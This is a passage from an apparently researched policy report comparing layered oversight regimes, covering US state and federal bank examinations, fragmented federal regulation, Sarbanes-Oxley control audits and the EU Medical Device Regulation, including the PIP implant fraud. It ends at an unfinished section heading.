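Some banks started adjusting their figures in the two quarters before a federal visit. Agarwal and colleagues think these banks were preparing for tougher examiners. If so, the true difference in strictness is larger than it appears from the ratings.

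### State leniency and bank failures

A tougher rating isn't necessarily a more accurate one, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings with how banks fared. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A failure rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gap about 40% larger. In states with wider gaps, banks also repaid less of the government's 2008 rescue money, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at steeper discounts.

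A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5, if federal examiners had been tougher on it than state examiners in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between federal and state toughness raised the likelihood by about 40%, even after controlling for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction.

Examiners themselves decide which banks are problem banks, so unusually harsh federal examiners will give more banks a rating of 4 or 5 even if the banks' condition is no worse. Harsh examiners are less able to inflate the number of failures, although supervisors also influence when a bank closes. According to the slides for *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a later study that uses the same rotation, modern failures usually involve a supervisory decision. A lenient state regulator could delay closures and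 appear safer for a time, which would hide some of the harm that leniency does.

The link with failures is only a correlation across states. When Agarwal and colleagues put all four state measures into one calculation, that link disappeared but the link with problem banks remained, possibly because the two measures overlap. They acknowledge that treating these patterns as cause and effect would require further assumptions, and that the best number of troubled banks is probably above zero.

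### Why state examiners were more lenient

The best-supported explanation is that state regulators care more about the local economy. A harsh rating can lead to a closure or a merger with an out-of-state bank, and the state then loses jobs and lending. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% larger when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and it also widened when house prices fell. State examiners were therefore most lenient when their banks were most likely to be in trouble.

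A local slump can cause both bank failures and lenient ratings, which complicates the evidence on failures. A state may have many failures because its economy collapsed, and its examiners may have made little difference.

The gap was also smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners, although the effect of training faded when the analysis included other measures. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

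Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation for state examiners' leniency. State examiners were no more lenient in states with more convictions of officials for corruption. If examiners had gone easy on banks in the hope of a job, more of them should have moved into the financial industry from lenient states, but fewer did. The team took this as a sign that those states had less able examiners. It counted the moves from online CVs, and they are a rough measure of either ability or temptation.

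State examiners were also more lenient towards larger banks, which pay them higher fees. The team noted that this could reflect the fees, how much large banks matter to local jobs, or how hard these banks are to understand. The evidence against corruption as a cause is therefore weaker than the evidence for local economic pressure.

### The state supervisors' reply

In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) attributed some of the leniency to "regulatory capture", meaning that state regulators served the banks they oversaw. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state regulators, sent them a detailed objection in March 2012, calling this insulting and unsupported. The economists dropped the claim from the later version.

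CSBS also complained that the paper opened with the collapse of Washington Mutual, which had two federal regulators and no state regulator, and argued that regulators had treated the largest banks far more gently than small ones. Both points are fair, but neither explains why ratings at the same small bank changed with the examiner.

CSBS also argued that a bank's condition can change between two visits. William Haraf, then California's banking commissioner, made the same point to Rehm in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Amit Seru, one of the economists, replied that such changes would not run in one direction for 15 years. Seru was right, since the economists used the rotation because its schedule was fixed.

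A more serious objection is that state and federal supervisors work together, sharing information and often attending each other's meetings with banks. Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told Rehm that the difference between the examinations came down largely to who signed the report. If they usually settled ratings together, their recorded ratings should be more alike, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

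Cooperation could also exaggerate the gap. CSBS said that state and federal examiners were especially likely to work together when they expected a downgrade. If federal examiners then took the lead, a downgrade that state examiners had started would be recorded as federal. The economists left out concurrent examinations, and got the same results without the larger FDIC banks, where joint examinations were normal. Shared work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

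CSBS was also right that regulators sometimes changed ratings between examinations. They did so often during the financial crisis. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that ratings did not change between examinations, and later that they rarely did. Such changes could blur the comparison in the last years of the data.

The claim that state examiners undid federal downgrades has weaker support than the main result. CSBS noted that in the draft the FDIC gave more upgrades as well as more downgrades. In the later version, state examiners gave 54% of the upgrades at FDIC banks, while the shares of downgrades had changed only slightly. The rotation itself also produces some of this pattern, because the next examiner after a federal downgrade is usually from the state and will record the improvement if the bank has fixed the problem.

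The most important objection is that a harsher rating may be wrong. Examiners use judgement, and state examiners may understand a local economy better. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied differences between individual examiners. Their ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model based only on hard data, although moderately limiting the weight of subjective components improved the predictions. Tougher examiners also caused banks to cut lending for years. The rotation study found no effect on loan growth, but a turn of 12 to 18 months may be too short to reveal one.

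Regulators have since tried to narrow the role of judgement. On 4 December 2026, FFIEC (2026), the council of federal and state regulators that maintains the CAMELS rating system, announced final revisions that focus on risks with a material effect on a bank's finances. The proposal published in May would generally reserve management ratings of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create such a risk, and give paperwork less weight. These changes should reduce disagreement, because state and federal examiners differ most on management. The proposal would also stop counting a bank's response to earlier recommendations as a factor in the management rating. That could weaken alternating examinations, because each examiner needs to notice whether the bank fixed the problems the other found.

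### Taking turns and examining together

The main comparison is between alternating examiners, so it cannot show whether a bank is safer with two examiners than with one. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They compared banks that had moved from joint federal and state oversight to alternating examinations with similar federally chartered banks, over the two years before and after the change. The alternating banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the others, their reported bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points, and their costs also fell.

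The economists concluded that alternating examinations were more lenient than joint ones. They assumed that the stricter federal view had prevailed in joint examinations, so that the switch to alternation halved the number of strict examinations. But the switch also removed the second examiner from each round, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The test did not measure bank failures either.

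Alternation can delay correction even if every federal examiner does a thorough job. If a bank relaxes its lending standards just after a federal visit and the state examiner does not object a year later, the next federal examiner will arrive two years after the problem began, instead of one. At a small bank on the 18-month schedule, the federal examiner will arrive after three years. The bank may make many more bad loans in that time.

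Federal examiners used the same rating system as the states but found problems that state examiners had let pass, probably because the federal examiners had less at stake in the local economy and, in some cases, better training. A second assessor with the same employer and pressures would probably add less. Agarwal and colleagues recommended that Europe's planned system of shared bank supervision include tripwires that would let a more distant regulator intervene, especially in bad times and at large banks. The American rotation already has a tripwire, because a bank rated 3 or worse leaves the rotation and gets closer federal attention. However, a lenient state examiner can keep a weak bank in the rotation by rating it 2.

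## American companies answering to several federal agencies

State and federal bank examiners at least use the same rating system, but other American companies often answer to several federal agencies that write their rules and forms separately. Even a financial firm may have to satisfy the Federal Reserve, the Treasury Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees trading in futures and similar contracts.

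Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) made the first systematic estimate of the costs of regulatory fragmentation, which they define as several federal agencies overseeing a single issue. They studied companies' costs, productivity and growth but not safety, so their results don't show whether layering makes products safer. Their 2022 working paper, also titled *Regulatory Fragmentation*, gives the method and estimates in detail, though the published figures may differ slightly.

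### Measuring fragmentation

Every business day the government publishes the Federal Register, in which agencies announce proposed rules, final rules, hearings and enforcement actions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues collected its documents from 1994 to 2019, more than 780,000 in all, and ran an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They settled on 100 topics, each based on one of these groups. A group containing "habitat", "population" and "species", for example, became the topic of endangered species.

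Each topic gets a score for each year, equal to 1 minus the sum of the squares of the agencies' shares of the words written on it. If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, writes 5% of the words on a topic and the Federal Reserve writes 95%, the topic scores 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.095. If they write half each, it scores 0.5, and ten equal agencies would give 0.9. Aviation safety inspections averaged 0.36, while government purchasing from small businesses averaged 0.94.

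The algorithm then used each listed company's annual reports to identify the topics that mattered to its business. A company that devoted 70% of its report to a topic scoring 0.4 and 30% to one scoring 0.9 would score 0.55. Real annual reports cover many topics, so companies' scores lie close together. The hospital operator HCA was near the bottom with 0.73, and Wells Fargo was near the top with 0.87.

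The score counts words, not inspections or forms, so the team checked whether it reflected real oversight by searching the Register for companies' names. A wider range of agencies mentioned the companies with higher scores, but those companies did not name a significantly wider range of agencies in their own reports, except in the financial industry.

### The cost to companies

The team had 60,573 annual observations of listed companies. The table shows the average difference in a company's results in the year after its score rose by one standard deviation, or 0.027.

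| Outcome in the following year | Difference |
|---|---|
| Overheads as a share of assets | Higher by 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Lower by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Lower by 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | 4.2% slower |
| Asset growth | 5.7% slower |
| New stock market listings among close competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Number of close competitors | 6.1 fewer |

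The first three effects look small, but the increase in overheads is about 1% of a company's assets each year, or $10 million for a company with $1 billion of assets and typical overheads of about $270 million. The effect on growth is proportionally larger. Sales grew by about 11% a year on average, so losing four percentage points would remove more than a third of a typical company's growth.

Causation could run the other way, because a struggling company may attract more regulators. A company moving into new lines of business might also face more agencies and higher costs at the same time. Kalmenovitz and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. They controlled for each company's size, the number of topics in its report, and how much the agencies had written about those topics. The last control matters most because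 it separates the number of agencies from the amount of regulation.

The team also repeated the analysis without, in turn, companies that had changed industry, changed their number of divisions, or grown or shrunk by more than 20% in a year. Most estimates barely changed, but leaving out the last group cut the effect on sales growth by 44%. The results were similar with anywhere from 57 to 1,000 topics. According to a 2026 summary of the article, the published version adds a test in which the team matched companies' topics with the Register's at random 1,000 times to check that the pattern was not due to chance.

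The team looked for a sudden change in fragmentation that could serve as an experiment, as the fixed rotation did for bank examiners, but found none that was suitable. A company's score can therefore still rise because of what it chooses to write in its annual report. Moving less than 5% of the report from aviation inspections to small-business purchasing would raise the score by a full standard deviation. Several topics about penalties are among the most fragmented, so a company in legal trouble may write more about penalties, receive a higher score, and then grow more slowly because of the trouble.

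CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes a later study that uses Donald Trump's 2016 election as a natural experiment. Regulatory fragmentation fell sharply after the new administration took office, and companies that had faced the most fragmentation became more likely than others to attract takeovers. The administration also changed taxes and many other policies in the same period, which may also have affected the result.

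### Inconsistent rules and repeated rules

Two agencies may both ask how much pollution a factory emits. If their forms require the same figures, the company has to enter them twice. If one agency wants metric units and the other imperial, the company also has to convert them. In harder cases, it may not know which rule to follow.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested whether repetition or inconsistency costs companies more. Agencies write about a fifth of the Federal Register's documents jointly, and those that write a rule together are unlikely to contradict each other. The team therefore picked out companies whose reports dealt mostly with topics on which agencies usually wrote together. For these companies, the effect of fragmentation was about 21% smaller on overheads and about 47% smaller on return on assets. The team concluded that both repetition and inconsistency do harm, but inconsistency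 does more.

The evidence for that ranking is indirect, because nobody compared the rules for contradictions. Agencies that write a rule together may design one form instead of two, reducing repetition as well as contradictions. The differences in productivity and sales growth were small enough to be due to chance. If the ranking is right, it supports keeping the layers and coordinating them, since agencies can agree on units, definitions and deadlines without giving up a second check.

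Companies with higher scores also spent less on lobbying, probably because they could not tell which agency to lobby. Several agencies may therefore be harder to sway than one, although lobbying budgets are only a rough sign of influence. The published article also links some of the overlap to officials' careers. Officials were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into subjects outside its core expertise. An agency that expands for this reason may know less about the subject than the agency already regulating it.

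### Fewer weaknesses in internal controls

Xu (2024), in *Regulatory fragmentation and internal control weaknesses*, found fewer weaknesses in internal controls at American companies that faced more fragmented regulation. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate and its staff within the rules, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Alduhan (2026), in *Essays on Tax Avoidance*, suggests that having several regulators may strengthen both outside oversight and companies' own compliance.

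Xu's finding is compatible with the cost estimates, because a company that hires compliance staff to answer several agencies will have higher overheads, and those staff may also tighten its controls. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies with higher scores employed more people relative to their assets, at least in comparisons within the same industry and year. In the detection arithmetic, such a company adds effort instead of splitting a fixed amount among more regimes.

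Closer oversight normally uncovers more problems, so a lower count of weaknesses suggests that the companies really had fewer. But a company's managers and its auditor report the weaknesses, and a company that answers to several agencies may have more to lose by admitting one. Xu's outcome also concerns financial records, which are only loosely connected to product safety.

Alduhan's own results are also ambiguous. In 32,348 annual observations of American companies from 1995 to 2019, those under more fragmented regulation avoided less tax, and the link was stronger where agencies were more active. Better controls may have discouraged aggressive tax schemes, or compliance work may have left companies less money and time to devise them.

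### Two assessments of the same controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires two checks of a company's financial controls. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls too and give its own opinion. Managers and auditors both look for material weaknesses, flaws that could let a significant error into the accounts.

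The second assessment is only partly independent of the first. The auditor runs its own tests, but the company pays for them, and the auditor usually starts from the controls that management documented. The same firm also audits the company's accounts, in a combined audit.

Congress and the SEC have exempted most public companies from the auditor's assessment. The exemption covers companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, somewhat larger ones with little revenue, and many newly listed companies for up to five years.

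*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (June 2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used the exemption to compare costs. In a sample of 96 companies, those that needed the auditor's assessment had 19% higher costs than exempt companies. When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then levelled off. Larger companies paid more in total but less relative to their size. Auditors do not usually bill separately for work on controls, so GAO had to infer its cost from total fees.

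GAO examined 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had corrected their published accounts. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). The gap is consistent with the auditor's assessment helping, but chance could produce it in samples this small. All 100 companies had published wrong figures, so the comparison cannot show whether exempt companies make such errors more often. GAO found in 2013 that they did, but exempt companies are also smaller and younger, and may have weaker accounting departments for that reason.

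### Controls designed for the auditor

In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that companies had come to design controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness". Cunningham directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware and wants Congress to exempt more companies from the auditor's assessment. The complaint resembles the "auditism" that researchers found on Norwegian ships and fish farms.

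The best evidence that control reports often miss problems comes from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. From 2013 to 2022, between 8% and 26% of control reports issued before a material correction mentioned the underlying problem, compared with 50% to 60% of those issued afterwards. Cunningham concludes that the reports identify problems after the fact more than they warn of them in advance.

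These figures include only cases in which the controls failed. When an auditor finds a weakness and the company fixes it in time, there is no correction to count. Cunningham also cites a study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006, and stresses that only 59% fixed the problem within a year. That rate is disappointing for a warning system, but it means more than 400 companies repaired a known flaw.

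The total number of corrections is harder to interpret. It peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and was 479 in 2024, more than 25% above its 2020 level. Cunningham argues from this pattern that the act has not materially reduced errors. But the peak came soon after the new audits began, so, as with recalls, it may partly reflect closer checking that uncovered old mistakes.

Cunningham also says that auditors have spent less time on difficult accounting judgements because they had to document and test so many controls. The testimony bases this claim on practitioners' reports and gives no measurements of it. It also cites a survey that put the average company's compliance work at $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year.

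Cunningham concedes that the act had some success against earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices to make results look better. One study compared companies just above and just below the size at which the auditor's assessment becomes compulsory. Those above it made less use of the accounting entries that managers can most easily adjust. This is better evidence than a comparison of large and small companies, because companies so close in size should be much alike. But some companies deliberately stay below that size, for instance by buying back their own shares, and their managers may have more to hide. Cunningham adds that the improvement was greatest in the act's early years and that later evidence is mixed.

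The most direct evidence on safety comes from companies that the FDA inspects. Larger public companies had to start auditing their financial controls in 2004, while smaller ones had no new duty to report on theirs until 2007. *Operational Externalities of Intense Scrutiny over Financial Reporting Controls* (Down, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2022) examines whether these audits drew attention away from manufacturing. If they did, FDA inspectors should have found more deficiencies at the larger companies.

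They became less likely to find any. The improvement appeared in comparison with the years before the audits and, when the team used only the smaller of the newly audited companies, in comparison with companies that had no new duty. Down and colleagues suggest several reasons. For example, a system that tracks stock for the accounts can also help a factory manage its materials, and internal auditors hired to check the books can also check production.

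The benefit was larger at companies with more cash and smaller at companies in financial distress. Down and colleagues infer that companies short of money focused on their financial controls at the expense of other compliance.

The FDA's inspectors had no part in the financial audits, so closer auditing could not change how thoroughly they inspected. That makes their findings a better measure than the number of corrected accounts. Inspection deficiencies don't directly measure harm to patients, and the companies above and below the size limit may have differed in other ways. But the result is evidence against the claim that paperwork for one regime necessarily takes effort away from safety work for another.

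### Reporting one cyberattack several times

Inconsistent rules are especially awkward when a company has little time. A rule that banking regulators adopted in 2021 required a bank to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident had occurred. A 2023 SEC rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose an incident publicly after judging it important to investors. A listed bank that reached both conclusions at noon on a Monday would have to notify its regulator by the end of Tuesday and file its public disclosure by Friday.

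GAO held an industry panel on overlapping federal rules in September 2025 and published a summary in 2026. According to CU Times, a trade publication for credit unions, panel members from several industries said that federal rules can require similar incident reports with different deadlines, definitions and data. They complained that their organisations spent time and money on compliance that could have gone into stronger defences. They mainly asked agencies to harmonise the reports.

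The panel members represent the companies that bear the cost, and their complaint does not measure any loss of security. Some of the reports also serve different purposes. A bank regulator needs to know quickly whether customers can still reach their money, while investors need to know what the attack will cost, so dropping either report would leave someone uninformed. If the agencies shared one definition of an incident and asked for the same basic facts, companies would avoid much of the rework and every recipient would still get a report. The findings on jointly written rules suggest that savings are most likely here.

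A second report does nothing to limit the attack it describes. It can improve safety only if the agency that receives it warns other companies or changes its own supervision, and the people writing it may be the same ones trying to get the attacker out of the network. The panel also recommended that agencies develop measurable ways to evaluate whether their cybersecurity rules work. These measures would also test the industry's complaint.

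## Medical devices and software in Europe

Most EU requirements for medical devices are in one law, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. Manufacturers usually meet these requirements by following several technical standards, each with its own documents, and a notified body checks the result. Like the capital ratios for banks, the standards are layers within one regime, and they depend heavily on shared evidence.

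### One product through the rules

The manufacturer of the lung cancer software first has to work out the software's risk class. The classes run from I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed tumour can be fatal, but under EU guidance the class also depends on how far doctors rely on the software. If a radiologist also examines every X-ray, the manufacturer may be able to argue for class IIb.

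Software's risk class determines how much outside checking it gets. Before the MDR, manufacturers could put much diagnostic software in class I and declare it compliant themselves. Regulators can also misjudge risk. According to the 2012 commentary *Medical Device Regulation*, 78% of the devices in the FDA's high-risk recalls over five years had been approved as lower risk or exempted from review.

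The manufacturer then has four main bodies of work to document:

- **Quality system (ISO 13485).** The firm sets out how it controls design, suppliers, complaints and corrections.
- **Risk management (ISO 14971).** The firm lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and keeps the list up to date after sale.
- **Software life cycle (IEC 62304).** The firm records requirements, design, tests, releases and bug fixes. It has to record more if a fault could cause serious injury or death.
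- **Clinical evaluation.** The firm uses studies and published research to show that the software's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. The MDR itself requires this.

Suppose the software tends to miss small tumours on scans from older X-ray machines. The table shows how the firm's records of this problem move between the files.

| Record | Written mainly for | Reused in |
|---|---|---|
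| "Missed tumour on older machine" as a hazard | Risk management | Software requirements, clinical evaluation, user instructions |
| A test that the software rejects scans from unsupported machines | Software life cycle | Risk file, as proof that the safeguard works |
| A study of how many tumours the software misses | Clinical evaluation | Risk file, to estimate how likely a miss is |
| Hospitals' complaints about missed tumours | Quality system | Risk file, bug list, periodic safety reports |

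Most of this reuse is sensible, because separate versions of the same facts would soon disagree. Each new use is also a chance to spot a gap. For example, a programmer writing the rejection test will ask which machines count as unsupported. But if nobody thinks of the older machines at the start, the firm will write no requirement for them, run no test and leave their scans out of the study. All four sets of documents will then be consistent with one another and have the same omission.

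For a class IIb product of this kind, the notified body audits the quality system and reads the technical documentation for a sample of the firm's devices. It returns at least once a year and has to renew the certificate within five years. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

The best recent source on how this works is the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), which covers the rules up to the end of 2024. In a survey for the evaluation, 71% of notified bodies reported that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Outside reviewers therefore do find gaps, but the figure does not distinguish minor ones, such as a missing appendix, from serious ones, such as a missing group of patients. Refusals are weaker evidence about safety. Manufacturers reported that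 55% of 1,149 refused applications were turned down because the device was outside the types that the notified body was authorised to certify.

The manufacturer's paperwork continues after sale, with a plan for monitoring the software, another for collecting clinical data, a report on those data and a periodic safety update. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), published with its proposals for reform, describes these documents as overlapping and often containing the same information. Notified bodies and national authorities also assess the same serious incidents in parallel.

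### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved implants filled with medical-grade silicone. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. In that period it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the auditors. The auditors saw records that PIP had prepared for them, so more visits of the same kind would probably not have uncovered the fraud.

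After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. The regulator had evidence from patients, a source that PIP did not control. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

The FDA had found other problems much earlier. It inspected PIP's factory in 2000 because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and then sent a warning letter about poor manufacturing controls. The letter did not concern the silicone gel, but it was a reason to look harder at the company. PIP still kept its European certificate for another decade. A second regime's findings may not make anyone safer if assessors under the first regime do not act on them.

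Three other checks would have had a better chance of exposing the fraud than another announced audit:

- **Surprise visits** would have left PIP little time to hide containers and records.
- **Comparing purchases with sales** could have revealed the missing gel. If PIP had sold 100,000 implants containing 300 grams each, it would have needed 30 tonnes of approved gel. Invoices for 10 tonnes would have left two-thirds of the implants unexplained.
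- **Testing implants** would have bypassed the paperwork. If half of the implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have included at least one of them 97% of the time, and a test able to tell the gels apart would then have exposed it.

These figures are illustrative, and a determined company could have forged invoices too. Unannounced audits might also have missed the fraud if the auditors read only the usual documents.

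In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that, under the old rules, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply, but PIP was hiding that evidence. Courts in France and Germany reached conflicting conclusions about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

The Commission recommended surprise audits in 2013, and the MDR made them compulsory at least once every five years. During these visits, the notified body must test a sample of the devices or of the production process. For class III devices, which include breast implants, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made. A lead auditor should normally audit the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row.

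These rules suit factories better than software firms, which have no raw materials to inspect. For software, the closest equivalent to testing an implant is running the version that hospitals use on X-rays that the manufacturer did not choose. Auditors who read the development records during a surprise visit would still be checking shared evidence.

The Commission now argues that surprise audits on a fixed schedule add little for firms that consistently comply. But PIP appeared to comply. TÜV-Verband, the testing industry's association, objected in a German press release, *Medizinprodukte*, that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other checks. Its members, which include TÜV Rheinland, earn money from audits. Another trade group wants notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, so that they can target their oversight by risk,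 according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Targeting saves effort, but a well-hidden fraud produces no warning sign to target, so some visits would have to remain random.

### Devices approved first in Europe or first in America

Faulty metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also damaged confidence in the old European rules. The Commission traced such cases partly to a lack of clinical data, a problem that better factory audits could not have solved.

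Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, examined 309 new devices for the heart, bones and joints, or nerves that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. The United States also approved 206 of the devices, 129 of them after Europe did.

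| Where the device was approved first | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including devices never approved in the United States | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2.

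At the time, the FDA usually required clinical trials showing that a new high-risk device was safe and effective. In Europe, a manufacturer had to show that its device was safe and performed as intended, and could often rely on data about similar products. The study therefore mainly compares stricter evidence requirements with looser ones. It doesn't test the effect of layering, because both groups ended up with two approvals: all 77 devices approved first in the United States were later approved in Europe, and the other 129 were approved first in Europe and later in the United States.

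Comparing the 103 devices approved only in Europe with the 206 approved in both Europe and the United States would come closer to testing whether the number of regimes affects safety. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for European-only approval but did not set out to test its effect. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a company whose device was failing in Europe might never apply to the FDA.

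Closer scrutiny, which can raise the number of recalls, probably doesn't explain this result. Devices sold in both markets had two sets of regulators looking for faults, yet the group that included all the devices sold only in Europe had more alerts. Timing is a more serious concern, because the first patients to receive a device may face early faults that the manufacturer may correct before the device reaches a second market.

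Outsiders had little chance to check the evidence behind European approvals. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for only 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, could not obtain the clinical data that notified bodies had used, so they used assessments that Austrian researchers had written to help decide which treatments public insurance should cover. In their sample, European approval came three to seven years before American approval, and only seven of the 27 European-approved devices also had FDA approval.

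These studies describe the rules that the MDR replaced. They support its demand for more clinical evidence, but cannot show whether devices have become safer under it.

### The Commission's 2025 evaluation

The Commission reported no major safety crisis since the new rules came in, and concluded that the MDR had strengthened safety requirements and oversight. It assessed the rules' effectiveness in five areas and gave a positive score only to the monitoring of devices after sale. It gave negative scores for legal certainty and trust, notified bodies and clinical evidence, how the market works, and simplification.

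Serious incident reports rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, while reports of corrective action rose by about 1%. Manufacturers may have reported more harmless events, or authorities may have failed to turn new information into corrections. The Commission could not tell whether devices had changed or only the reporting, partly because most devices in use were still approved under the old rules. It also had no reliable earlier figures for incidents, devices on the market or the cost of compliance. The absence of a scandal is also weak evidence of safety, because PIP sold its implants for years before anyone exposed it.

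The cost figures are better, though still rough. The table gives average costs for the most recent certificates that manufacturers and notified bodies reported in separate surveys.

| Type of certificate | Manufacturer's total cost | Notified body's fee | Total yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality system | €882,988 | €48,968 | €73,244 |
| Product's technical documentation | €385,617 | €68,309 | €48,503 |

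The fees are a small part of the total, and most of the money goes on the firm's own work, including staff, documents and clinical data. Some of that work makes the product safer and some only describes it, but the surveys do not separate the two. Only 56 manufacturers gave a figure for the quality certificate and 33 for the product certificate, so a few large firms could have raised the averages considerably.

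Certification usually takes 13 to 24 months when it covers both the quality system and the product. Notified bodies and manufacturers each account for about half of that time. A shortage of notified bodies caused long delays in the early years. By October 2025 there were 51 for medical devices, and the companies and other groups the Commission consulted no longer saw capacity as a main problem. The Commission still listed limited capacity among the causes of the system's difficulties.

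By October 2024, manufacturers had submitted 28,069 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates. The Commission's figure for certificates under the old rules is 25,034. Applications had passed that total, but certificates had reached only 42% of it, although the Commission describes the number of certificates as comparable to the old total. The gap does not measure lost products, because one certificate can cover several devices and many older devices can stay on sale under their old certificates until 2027 or 2028.

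Nobody knows how many devices have disappeared because of the rules. In a 2024 industry survey, 52% of manufacturers planned to move their devices for rare conditions to the MDR, and 29% planned to move none. Hospital pharmacists reported widespread shortages, but manufacturers had sent authorities only 40 warnings about supply interruptions that could endanger patients since January 2025, when they became compulsory. About a third of the warnings were for devices with no alternative. A child who cannot get the right size of implant may be worse off because of the rules, but counts of device failures will not include that harm.

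The Commission found no major contradictions between the MDR and other EU laws, although few respondents to its consultation thought the laws fitted together well. One of its examples is a direct conflict, because the Batteries Regulation calls for batteries that users can remove, while a medical device may need a sealed battery compartment to stay sterile. Other examples involve duplicated work, such as reporting the same incident under both device and cybersecurity law. The AI Act will add duties for medical software.

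### The dispute over weaker evidence rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler MDR. It estimated savings of €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025).

Manufacturers say that the current rules make them prove the same thing repeatedly. A company whose device has worked well for 15 years needs a new clinical evaluation to keep selling it, and different notified bodies may ask for different evidence. Small firms find this hardest because they have fewer staff and fewer sales to spread the cost over. The Commission accepts much of this case, saying that tight limits on using data from equivalent devices have caused duplicate clinical studies even where sufficient evidence already existed.

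EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, whose members include doctors who use the devices, supports the MDR as a safeguard for patients but calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and for devices that hospitals make themselves. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, welcomed a Commission regulation in May that aims to make conformity assessment more predictable and consistent. Such changes can reduce rework without reducing the evidence behind an approval.

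IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments for the country's public health insurance system, opposes weaker evidence rules (IQWiG 2025). It argues that most first-of-their-kind high-risk devices need randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the device, and that such trials are now common enough to show that manufacturers can run them. IQWiG itself needs the results to judge whether a device helps patients more than existing treatments, which is a different question from whether the device is safe enough to sell.

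IQWiG's main example is Evoque, an artificial heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel. Evoque received European approval in October 2023, before full results from its main studies were available, so patients were receiving it on preliminary evidence. One-year results from the larger study appeared a year later, and the full report was still unpublished when IQWiG wrote in September 2025. The example supports IQWiG's demand for openness. It also shows that a strict law does not guarantee complete evidence before sale, because the MDR was already in force.

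The two sides are closer on old and low-risk devices than on new, high-risk ones. IQWiG would accept lighter rules for low-risk devices and for renewing certificates, which would relieve some of the burden that manufacturers describe. It is harder to decide how much evidence from similar devices should count towards approval of a new high-risk one. Hwang and colleagues studied new devices and found more alerts under the looser evidence standard, which supports caution in those cases. Their findings give little reason to require fresh evidence for familiar devices.

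The reform is still under negotiation. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents member governments, reported that the full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027.

### One audit for several countries

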